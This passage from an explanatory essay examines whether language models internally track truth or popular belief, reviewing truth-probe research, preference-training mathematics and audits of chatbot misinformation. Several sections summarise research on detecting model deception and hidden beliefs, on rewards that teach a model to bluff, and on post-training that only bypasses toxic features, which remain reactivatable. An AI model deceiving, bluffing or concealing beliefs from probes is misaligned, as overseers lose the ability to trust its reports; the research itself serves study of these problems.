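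Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model, behaves in some of the ways the hypothesis predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues asked it to complete statements about which language somebody speaks. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower than after true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. Adding a multiple of *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻ to the activations in one layer tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. These results don't show that Llama computes truth by the cancellation in the toy model, which Ravfogel and colleagues present as one possible mechanism.

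In the toy model, "true" means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training text. The false attributes are random, whereas a popular misconception repeats the same wrong answer, like the single false rule in Krestnikov's experiments. If most text on the subject stated that people use 10% of their brains, the toy model would memorise that figure and classify it as true.

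Flat-Earth claims often appear among other falsehoods, while the brain myth often appears among ordinary facts, so co-occurrence would do much more to help a model mark the rare belief as false than the common one. Real text also contains clues that the toy model leaves out, such as logical connections between facts.

### What else a truth probe could be detecting

A probe trained on true and false statements can use any feature that separates them. Levinstein and Herrmann made this objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), where they showed that an earlier kind of truth probe failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark deal with that failure by including negated statements, but they concede, citing the same paper, that their simple and uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Their check against probable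 text does not help separate truth from common belief, because a statement such as "Paris is not in France" may be probable as text even though almost nobody believes it.

The objection is strongest against methods that try to find truth without any labels. Contrast-consistent search, the best known of these, takes a yes-or-no question and appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. It then looks for a probe whose two probabilities, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, behave like a confident and consistent person's. For each question, the loss is

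[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy both conditions. For example, a probe could track majority opinion by setting *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 whenever most people would answer "yes", and the reverse whenever most would answer "no". Both terms would then be zero for every question, including those on which most people are wrong. This probe therefore has the same loss as one that tracks the truth perfectly, although training may not find it.

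Farquhar and colleagues tested unsupervised probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They gave the model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added a randomly chosen opinion from "Alice". The prompt explained that Alice was an expert and that everyone agreed with her. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might only have been detecting whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the prompt.

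A subtler experiment avoids that problem. In the prompt's examples, Alice correctly named the topic of a text unless it was about a company. She then gave a wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. The prompt also included new texts about companies without stating Alice's answers. Contrast-consistent search was run many times with different random starting values, and almost half of the resulting probes predicted Alice's answer on these texts instead of the correct one. Other unsupervised methods mostly identified the correct topic.

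Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, because the labels excluded Alice's opinion. But labels can only exclude a feature that differs from them somewhere in the training data, and common belief about where cities are seldom differs from the truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) acknowledges the same difficulty. Its experiments leave out statements that mention particular people, which reduces the risk of detecting those people's beliefs, but not the risk of detecting public opinion.

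Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out another problem: a two-way probe has to call every statement true or false. They tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements used invented names, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate, so the models could not have learned whether they were true. The researchers let the two-way probes abstain when uncertain, but difference-of-means probes still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. These probes also transferred poorly between topics, in contrast to Marks and Tegmark's results.

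A probe with separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither" performed and transferred better. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, although they would be if the models placed every statement on a single scale. Steering the models along its "true" direction also affected the correct words more specifically than steering along the difference of means (0.439 against 0.155 on a standardised scale). A middling score from a two-way probe is therefore hard to interpret. For the brain myth, it could mean that the model has conflicting evidence or none, or that the probe is poor.

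### Why popular misconceptions are the test case

Most test statements are either true and widely believed or false and rarely believed. A probe for truth and a probe for common belief classify all of these the same way, and their results differ only on statements that the majority gets wrong.

| Statement | Verdict of a truth probe | Verdict of a common-belief probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | true |
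| The Earth is flat | false | false |
| People use only 10% of their brains | false | true |
| Over a day, people use all of their brains | true | false |

If 2 in every 100 test statements are like those in the last two rows, a perfect detector of common belief scores 98%. High accuracy on ordinary facts is therefore very weak evidence that a probe can distinguish truth from popularity.

Farquhar and colleagues tried their unsupervised methods on TruthfulQA, which seems the obvious test. They showed Chinchilla a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true. The probes did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt included the Professor Smith instructions from Lin and colleagues, with or without the professor. Those instructions ask for questions to be interpreted literally, which should have made no difference if the probes were reading a fixed record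 of what is true. The effect was less consistent in other models, and the researchers did not sort the misconceptions by how many people believe them.

TruthfulQA's superficial clues to the right answer are a problem for probes too. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a classifier trained on TruthfulQA's answers scored 0.731 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) because the true answers were longer and more hedged than the false ones. A probe could rely on the same differences, so even good results on TruthfulQA would need a check for style.

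A better test would use short statements in a uniform style and record how many people believe each one. *TruthEval* (2024), a collection of statements for testing models, does some of this by separating misconceptions, which most people believe, from conspiracy theories, which a small group believes fiercely. A probe that tracks truth should reject both kinds equally, while one that tracks common belief should accept the misconceptions.

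*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) held truth constant in a similar way, by comparing false statements that a historical figure would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the figure would not have believed. Prompting a model to play a figure such as Darwin changed what it said, but truth probes detected little change in its internal representation of what is true. This is encouraging, although representing what Darwin believed is different from representing that 60% of the public believes something.

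Researchers can also exclude the most interesting cases when they choose test questions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that probes fail when a model plays a character who denies established facts. To check that the model knew each fact, the researchers asked the ordinary assistant each question five times and discarded those it got wrong. This is sensible in a study of lying, but it would discard the question about the brain myth for any model that repeats the myth, and hidden knowledge would matter most in those models.

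### Representing what other people believe

A model can predict text better if it represents beliefs that it does not treat as true. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives the example of a text that starts arguing that rutabagas (swedes) are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone with this rare, false belief would think. For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues expect models to have features for superstitions and for the beliefs of political groups and cultures.

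There is direct evidence that language models represent what individual characters believe. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. If she doesn't see it, "The jug contains oat milk" is false but Noor believes it. Zhu and colleagues trained one set of probes to detect whether such a statement was true in the story and another to detect whether the main character believed it.

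Many of the model's attention heads (the components that move information between words) carried enough information to determine what was true. Predictions of what the character believed were no better than chance for most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy for a group in the middle layers. Some heads carried both pieces of information, so a single probe could sort statements into all four combinations of true or false and believed or not believed.

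Zhu and colleagues then changed these activations while the model answered questions about the stories. Without the change, the model correctly reported a character's false belief only 33% of the time. Pushing the activations towards the combination "the character believes it, but it is false" raised this to 66%, but lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% on stories in which the character was right. A random push left the score on false beliefs at 33%. The model therefore uses this information when it answers, although before the intervention it often failed to use it correctly.

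The barista's belief is much simpler than public opinion, because the story contains everything needed to work it out and the answer is yes or no. Prevalence is a quantity the model has to remember from training. To look for it, researchers could collect claims with known survey figures and fit weights *v* and a constant *c* so that *v·h* + *c* predicts the percentage of people who believe each claim. The probe would have to work on new claims, especially misconceptions, where a probe that tracked only truth would predict the wrong percentage. If *v* clearly differed from the truth direction, training could, at least in principle, change how the model uses one without disturbing the other.

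Separate representations also make truth harder to find, because a model that represents more perspectives has more features that look like knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes an improved unsupervised probe, but reports that prompts leading a model to simulate someone else's knowledge still affect the probe.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

A model may output "yes" when asked about the brain myth while a probe on its activations classifies the myth as false. This disagreement does not necessarily mean that the model knows the truth and is hiding it. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) examined such disagreements in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and divided them into three classes.

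In "confabulation", the model's answer is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure, as when the model gives "yes" a probability of 95% and the probe gives "false" 55%. In "deception", the model's answer is just as confident and wrong, but the probe is confident and right, as when it gives "false" 97%. Liu and colleagues keep the word "deception" because others had used it, but they do not claim that the model intends to deceive. "Heterogeneity" is a pattern across many questions, in which the probe does better on some and the model's own answers do better on others.

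They compared the two methods on general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and short factual claims (CREAK). The results for GPT-J were as follows.

| Test | Model's answers correct | Probe correct | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The combined method takes a weighted average of the two probabilities. Its advantage on SciQ shows that the model's answers contained correct information that the probe had missed. Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the answer was uncertain, and much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. Only CREAK had a substantial number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on it. The model's answers there were no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a different prompt would have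 changed the results considerably.

The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from many labelled examples while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it scored 6.9 percentage points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. So a probe can outperform a model's answers simply because it was trained on the task.

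When a base model answers "yes" to a popular myth and a probe classifies the myth as false, the disagreement may not be a fault. The model's answer predicts what a writer would put next, while the probe estimates whether the claim is true, so both can be accurate. To show that the model knows the myth is false, researchers would need a probe that had passed the test on other misconceptions, and evidence that the model can use the same information when it answers.

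Probes have become more accurate as models have improved, but they are still not reliable enough to establish what a particular model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 31 models whose prompts led them to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, having verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. The detectors that relied on activations or answer probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had used the same kind of evidence to verify the beliefs.

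## How post-training lowers the rate of assertion

Developers who want a base model to stop repeating popular errors have to change its answers, whatever it represents internally. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give an example close to the brain myth. They want a model to be aware of "a common misconception believed by 50% of people" without claiming that it is true in half of its answers about it. Post-training methods differ in what they learn from and in how they change the probabilities of possible answers. When most people believe a falsehood, whether the trained model repeats it depends mostly on who or what judges the answers.

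### Fine-tuning on written answers

In the simplest method, developers train the model to predict good answers to a collection of prompts, using the same loss as before, −log *q*. The answer to a question about the brain myth might be "No, people use virtually all of their brains." Training on that answer raises the probability of "No" after the question and so lowers the probability of "Yes". The training directly covers only the prompts in the collection, but it can affect others because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

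Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it also trains the model to match the frequencies in its text. If randomly chosen members of the public wrote the answers, the model would learn to affirm the brain myth about 60% of the time. Fine-tuning lowers the assertion rate only if the writers know better than the public or check their answers.

### Learning a reward from human comparisons

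Rafailov and colleagues point out that it is often easier to collect people's judgements of which answer is better than to collect answers written by experts. In the usual procedure, the fine-tuned model produces two answers to a prompt and a rater picks one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices by

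*P*(rater prefers *A* to *B*) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B),

where σ is the same S-shaped function that turns a probe's score into a probability. Equal scores mean that each answer wins half the time, and a gap of 1.1 means that the higher-scoring answer wins 75% of the time. Training lowers −log σ(*r*_preferred − *r*_rejected), averaged over all the comparisons.

The language model itself has not changed at this stage. But the reward model can score answers to prompts that no rater has seen, so a limited number of comparisons can influence a much larger number of answers. The raters' mistakes can also influence those answers.

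### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Developers next give the language model many prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without any restraint, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose probabilities are π_ref. The training maximises

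average reward − β × *D*(π‖π_ref),

where π stands for the new probabilities, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the size of the penalty. The prompts can be different from those in the comparisons, and the training can affect further prompts through the shared parameters.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). The divisor *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when there are only two answers to compare, which leaves

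new odds of the false answer = old odds × exp[(*r*_false − *r*_true)/β].

Suppose the model starts by asserting the brain myth 60% of the time, so the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the true answer's reward is higher by 5β, the new odds are 1.5 × e^(−5), or about 0.01, and the assertion rate falls to 1%. The same reward gap would lower the assertion rate of a falsehood that started at 99% only to 40%. If the starting model gave the true answer zero probability, no finite reward could make the model produce it.

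Real training only approximates this solution. The derivation assumes that the model can assign any probabilities and that training continues until it reaches the optimum, but developers often stop early.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It needs only prompts with pairs of answers, one preferred (*y*_w) and one rejected (*y*_l). Rearranging the solution above gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

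*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*).

Any change in the model's probabilities therefore implies a set of rewards. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Putting the implied rewards into the loss for comparisons gives

*L* = −log σ(β log[π(*y*_w|*x*)/π_ref(*y*_w|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*_l|*x*)/π_ref(*y*_l|*x*)]).

If a rater chose "No, virtually all of it" over "Yes, only 10%", lowering this loss raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second. The adjustment is larger when the implied reward is higher for the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model's text can degenerate without this weighting.

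DPO trains the model directly on comparison data, which developers usually collect in advance, so it does not need the repeated cycle of generating and scoring new answers. However, it learns from the same human choices as the reward model, including any flaws in them.

### When the raters share the belief

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this training can distort human preferences even if the reward model captures them perfectly. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and training maximises the reward without penalising departures from the starting model, the trained model gives that answer every time. With the penalty, the odds of each answer also depend on the starting model, so any imbalance there carries over. In extreme cases minority preferences almost vanish, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

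Their examples are matters of taste, such as whether to recommend coffee or tea. The calculation below is an illustration that does not appear in their paper. It applies the same formula to false beliefs. Suppose that a share *h* of the raters holds a false belief, that the starting model asserts it at the same rate *h*, and that each rater prefers the answer he or she believes. The false answer then wins a share *h* of its comparisons with the true one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(*r*_false − *r*_true) = *h*, so the reward gap is

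*r*_false − *r*_true = ln[*h*/(1 − *h*)].

Putting this gap into the formula for the new odds gives

new odds = [*h*/(1 − *h*)] × [*h*/(1 − *h*)]^(1/β) = [*h*/(1 − *h*)]^(1 + 1/β).

At β = 1, training squares the odds that the model asserts a belief. For the flat Earth, the odds fall from 0.0204 to 0.0004, which lowers the assertion rate from 2% to 0.04%. For the brain myth, they rise from 1.5 to 2.25, which raises the rate from 60% to 69%. DPO gives the same result because it has the same optimum. The table compares the methods for a starting model that asserts each belief as often as the public does.

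| Training | Belief held by 2% | Belief held by 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the public's own answers | 2% | 60% |
| Public raters, β = 1 | 0.04% | 69% |
| Public raters, β = 0.5 | 0.001% | 77% |
| Public raters, β = 0.1 | practically 0% | 99% |
| Public raters, no penalty | 0% | 100% |
| Reward gap of 5β in favour of the true answer | 0.01% | 1% |

Training with these raters has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of β/(1 + β), so the figures for β = 1 match those for a temperature of 0.5. Unlike a change of temperature, preference training can reverse which answer is more likely, but it doesn't here because the raters agree with the text.

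Any procedure that follows the majority stops the model from asserting the false belief held by 2% of people, even if the procedure doesn't track truth. A developer who tested only rare errors would see the assertion rate fall almost to zero under every method in the table except fine-tuning on the public's answers. The methods differ more clearly on the falsehood that most people believe, where only the reward that tracks truth lowers the assertion rate.

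The calculation simplifies how raters behave. Some look things up, and many choose answers based on tone, length or clarity. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% even among trained raters in two earlier projects. A reward model also learns from many questions, so if raters usually prefer careful, well-supported answers, it may score the true answer about the brain higher even though most raters would have picked the false one.

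For the same reason, a model that people like has not necessarily lost its misconceptions. Good scores on tests of human preference largely reflect general capability. Ren and colleagues found that capability had a correlation of 78.7% with scores on MT-Bench, which uses language models as judges to approximate human preferences, and 62.1% with scores on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on the answers of anonymous models.

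Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model's probabilities match the raters' preferences. When they tested a practical version, their measure of mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 1.16 to 0.68 for one with 1.3 billion. Matching preferences is sensible when a model suggests drinks, but with public raters it would restore the 60% assertion rate for the brain myth, which post-training is supposed to remove.

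### Better judges

One obvious reply is to hire raters who know more than the public. If *k* is the share of raters who hold the false belief, the formula becomes

new odds = [*h*/(1 − *h*)] × [*k*/(1 − *k*)]^(1/β).

If only 10% of raters believe the brain myth, training at β = 1 lowers the rate at which the model asserts it from 60% to 14%, and a smaller penalty lowers the rate further. If 45% believe it, the rate at β = 1 falls only to 55%, because the starting model's preference for the false answer outweighs the raters' narrow majority for the correct one.

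Raters with a general education may not recognize a false belief, since 59% of the Brazilian graduates in Herculano-Houzel's survey believed the brain myth. Raters need to know the subject or have time to check. Checking is slow and expensive. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier project in which professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes for one short biography, and labelling 505 biographies cost about $2,000.

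Giving raters reliable sources is a cheaper way to keep them from judging answers by their own beliefs. The model can also consult sources when it answers, but then its answers depend on what it finds, and sources can bring a false belief back as well as remove it. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested the effect of deceptive evidence and reports that, in the hardest of its three settings, GPT-5's average belief score for false claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91 after three rounds.

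Developers can also replace the human raters with a language model that compares answers according to written principles, such as "prefer the answer that the best evidence supports." This principle directs the judging model to choose answers by evidence rather than popularity. But the judge was trained on the same kind of text as the model it is judging, so it may favor the same myth. The principle helps if the judge can identify the true answer when instructed to, even though it might not have given that answer itself.

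Automatic fact-checking depends less on what the judge believes, because a program compares each claim with a reference text. Its errors then come mostly from the reference text and the program that reads it. None of these remedies requires most people to know the truth about the brain, but each needs some signal that differs from popular opinion where popular opinion is wrong.

### Why training on some questions affects others

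Developers cannot correct every misconception one by one, so post-training has to carry over to questions it did not include. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) explains how this could happen. No single source in the training text is right about everything, but reliable sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can use these features to group sources into clusters, which Joshi and colleagues call personas. Fine-tuning on a few true answers could then lead the model to answer as the reliable cluster would, even on subjects the fine-tuning did not cover.

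They tested this with Alpaca, an early model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the questions in TruthfulQA. They trained it on 80% of the questions, then tested it on the remaining 164 and on 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BIG-bench, with topics that overlapped with TruthfulQA removed. The scores in the table's first column come from an automatic judge, and those in the other two come from people.

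| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic | TruthfulQA, human | BIG-bench, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA (ordinary trivia) | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO (web search questions) | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Since the training questions did not contain the facts needed for the test questions, the gain on TruthfulQA suggests a general change in how the model answers. Training on a fifth of TruthfulQA worked about as well as training on four fifths, and truthfulness also improved on categories that Joshi and colleagues had left out of the training. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, which they had expected because trivia questions seldom have a popular false answer that separates reliable sources from unreliable ones.

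The gain on BIG-bench was only 5.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of more than 10 points. Part of the larger gain on TruthfulQA may therefore come from habits that suit that test. Joshi and colleagues note that many of its questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer.

Another experiment supports the idea of clusters more directly. Joshi and colleagues trained a small network on arithmetic attributed to labelled sources. Each operation had a true and a false meaning, so one source might treat a symbol as addition and another as subtraction. In one version, two sources were usually right about all four operations and a third was usually wrong. The researchers then added a new source that was right about three operations, and the network tended to give the correct result for that source on the fourth. In the other version, every established source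 was right about some operations and wrong about others. The new source was again right about three operations, but the network gave false results for it on the fourth. The network extended truthfulness to the fourth operation only when the training text contained a group of sources that were usually right about all the operations.

Further tests on the first version showed that the network's activations carried both the true and the false result, whichever source the prompt named. Probes identified the true one 92 to 100% of the time and the false one 79 to 96% of the time. Fine-tuning may therefore only have to change which of the available answers the model gives. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found very similar truth directions before and after post-training in larger models, which is consistent with this explanation.

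Fine-tuning could lower the assertion rate for the brain myth by shifting the model to a different cluster of sources. Suppose, using invented figures, that careful sources affirm the myth 10% of the time and other sources 85%. A base model that draws one third of its answers from careful sources affirms it 60% of the time. If fine-tuning raises their share to 95%, the rate falls to about 14%. This shift alone cannot lower the rate below 10%, because careful sources repeat the myth that often. A rare belief such as a flat Earth has almost no support in careful sources, so the same shift nearly eliminates assertions of it. Errors that appear in textbooks and newspapers would need specific correction.

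### Rewards from fact-checking

Tian and colleagues replaced human raters with automatic estimates of how much of an answer is true. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, which are far behind current models. The models wrote several short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and several answers to each question about 150 medical conditions. GPT-3.5 extracted the factual claims from each text, and a smaller model checked every claim against Wikipedia. The text's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. The higher-scoring of any two texts for the same prompt became the preferred answer for DPO.

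They also tried a version that did not use Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The results below are for Llama-2, on people and conditions that the training had not covered.

| Version of Llama-2 | Biographies: right / wrong claims | Share right | Medical answers: right / wrong claims | Share right |
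|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on sample answers | 12.19 / 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 / 6.75 | 63.5% |
| Chat version, trained on human preferences | 19.03 / 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 / 5.50 | 63.6% |
| Rewarded for agreement with Wikipedia | 17.06 / 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 / 3.47 | 78.3% |
| Rewarded for agreement with itself | 11.31 / 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 / 4.80 | 70.4% |

The model trained with the Wikipedia reward made more correct claims and fewer wrong ones than the version fine-tuned on sample answers, so it did not improve just by writing less. Because the same automatic checker supplied both the reward and the test scores, Tian and colleagues also asked people to check texts by Llama-1. The human checkers found that accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6% for biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% for medical answers. GPT-4 rated most of the texts as less conversational.

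For popular misconceptions, the difference between the two rewards matters more than these averages suggest. If the model answers "10 percent" in 12 of 20 attempts at the brain question, a claim on the subject scores 0.6, and if it repeats the myth all 20 times, the claim scores the maximum of 1. As Tian and colleagues describe the method, the score doesn't depend on whether the text under review gave the most common answer. A reward for self-agreement can discourage the model from making claims it is unsure of, but it cannot identify an error the model makes consistently. A check against Wikipedia can identify such an error if the relevant article rejects the myth and the checker reads it correctly.

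The experiment did not test popular misconceptions separately, and many errors in biographies, such as a wrong birthplace, are probably inventions rather than widely held beliefs. The results show that gains from rewarding factual accuracy can carry over to new people and medical conditions, but not how well the reward works on a falsehood that a majority believes.

Later research has kept the general approach but changed the source of the reward. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses several automatic measures to decide which of two summaries is more faithful to the original, then trains on the pairs with DPO. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to long answers, with rewards based on rubrics. In both cases, the value of the training depends on whether the scoring system detects the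 errors that matter.

Rewards can also come from an answer key. If "no" earns 1 point on the brain question and anything else earns 0, the reward favours the true answer whatever the public believes. But an honest "I don't know" also earns 0, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when rewards of this kind teach a model to bluff. Developers can reduce the incentive to guess by penalising wrong answers more than abstentions, or by rewarding accurate statements of confidence.

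### Falsehoods in current chatbots

Outside audits in 2025 and 2026 found that chatbots still repeated many false claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Rates varied widely by product, and The Decoder reports 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini in the same audit. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims and found a rate of more than 28%.

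These figures do not cleanly measure whether post-training improved. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that between the 2024 and 2025 audits, developers had made chatbots decline fewer questions and given them access to the web. A chatbot that refuses to answer cannot repeat a falsehood, so fewer refusals can raise the assertion rate even if the model is no more mistaken than before. Unlike established myths, fresh news claims may also have appeared after the model's training ended, in which case the chatbot has to rely on what it finds online.

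Results also vary with the claims and the product. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well, but that some AI summaries in search results warranted more caution. When the British fact-checking organization Full Fact reported errors by Gemini, Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

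Some errors in such tests are refusals rather than assertions of the false claim. *LiveFact* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 1,390 fake news items from November 2025. The model correctly labelled 83.24% as fake and gave no verdict on another 5.97% because of safety refusals. Counting every missed item as a belief in fake news would therefore exaggerate the assertion rate.

Health questions are closer to the brain myth, because many rest on beliefs that the people asking them hold. A study in BMJ Open asked five popular chatbots 50 questions each on subjects such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition, and beSpacific summarized the result in its headline, *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026). *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that GPT-5 addressed patients' false assumptions in 88% of cases but went along with them in 73%. If both figures cover the same answers, at least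 61% did both, for example by pointing out the mistake and then giving advice that made sense only if the assumption were true. Counting only corrections would miss this problem.

The closest thing to a test of majority-held falsehoods comes from Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that surveys people's knowledge of the world. Gapminder (2017) asked the public in 14 rich countries 12 questions with three options each. People averaged 2.2 correct answers, although random guessing would have given 4, so they were systematically wrong and not just uninformed. Gapminder later gave chatbots 365 questions on global issues, which the *Artificial Worldview Benchmark* describes as questions that humans generally get wrong, so a model that followed the majority would do badly on them.

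WAB's *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a guide for teachers, reports that the chatbots far outperformed people in early 2025 but still held some misconceptions. *Analysis of Different LLMs (Large Language Models)*, a private analysis of Gapminder's data, found that every model scored above the 33% expected from guessing and that OpenAI's o3 did best. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test, but the results are still good evidence that a trained model can reject errors that most people make. They cannot separate the effect of post-training from that of better text prediction.

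They also show that a model that answers one wording of a question correctly may get another wrong. Gapminder's *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology* describes 108 ways of asking each question, all at a temperature close to zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered that North America generates around 14% of the world's waste when the prompt asked for a step-by-step explanation, but chose 42% when the prompt asked for museum poster text.

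## What post-training leaves unchanged inside the model

Suppose a model asserts the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains 60% of the time before post-training and 1% of the time after. Post-training may have erased whatever in the network made "10 percent" a likely answer. Or it may have left all of that in place and only kept it from affecting the answer when a user asks what is true, which researchers call bypassing. A model that no longer represents the myth can hardly report how many people believe it, so erasing could destroy that knowledge along with the false assertion, while bypassing should leave it usable. Some training changes not only what the model asserts but also whether the network represents a claim as true.

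### A bypass in a small model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave an early and unusually detailed example. They studied toxic language, not false beliefs, in GPT-2 medium, which was already small and old at the time. Each layer of this model contains a block that adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the activation *x*:

output = Σ *f*(*x·k*ᵢ) × *v*ᵢ.

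The model learned the vectors *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ in training. Each *k*ᵢ works as a detector. The function *f* is close to zero for negative inputs and grows for positive ones. An activation that resembles *k*ᵢ therefore adds a large amount of *v*ᵢ, which makes certain words more likely.

To find the vectors that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or not. The probe was right 94% of the time. They then searched the model for the *v*ᵢ whose directions were closest to the probe's, and several of these promoted swear words or insults. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, an automatic tool scored the model's output at an average toxicity of 0.453. Subtracting one of the vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the score to 0.305, which confirms that the vector contributes to toxic output.

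The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. The toxic vectors barely changed. Every part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means an identical direction. Many tiny changes across the layers had shifted the activations, so they matched the toxic detectors less closely. If training moves *x·k*ᵢ from 3 to −2, for instance, *v*ᵢ contributes almost nothing to the sum, although the model still contains it. Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating these vectors.

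The same arrangement would work well for the brain myth. The model would keep whatever produces "10 percent" for questions about what people think, and avoid it for questions about the brain. But toxicity, unlike a false belief, is largely a matter of vocabulary. The training was also brief, converging after about 6,000 pairs, and longer or more varied training might have changed the vectors themselves.

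### Where later models keep their facts

Du and colleagues looked for similar continuity in larger models. They compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with two later versions of each. One had only been fine-tuned on written answers, and the other, an "instruct" version, had gone through all of its developer's post-training.

To locate knowledge they used activation patching, a variant of the swapping procedure with which Marks and Tegmark found their truth directions. They paired a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with a false one that differed only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They swapped activations from the true statement into the false one, one layer and one word at a time, and after each swap recorded

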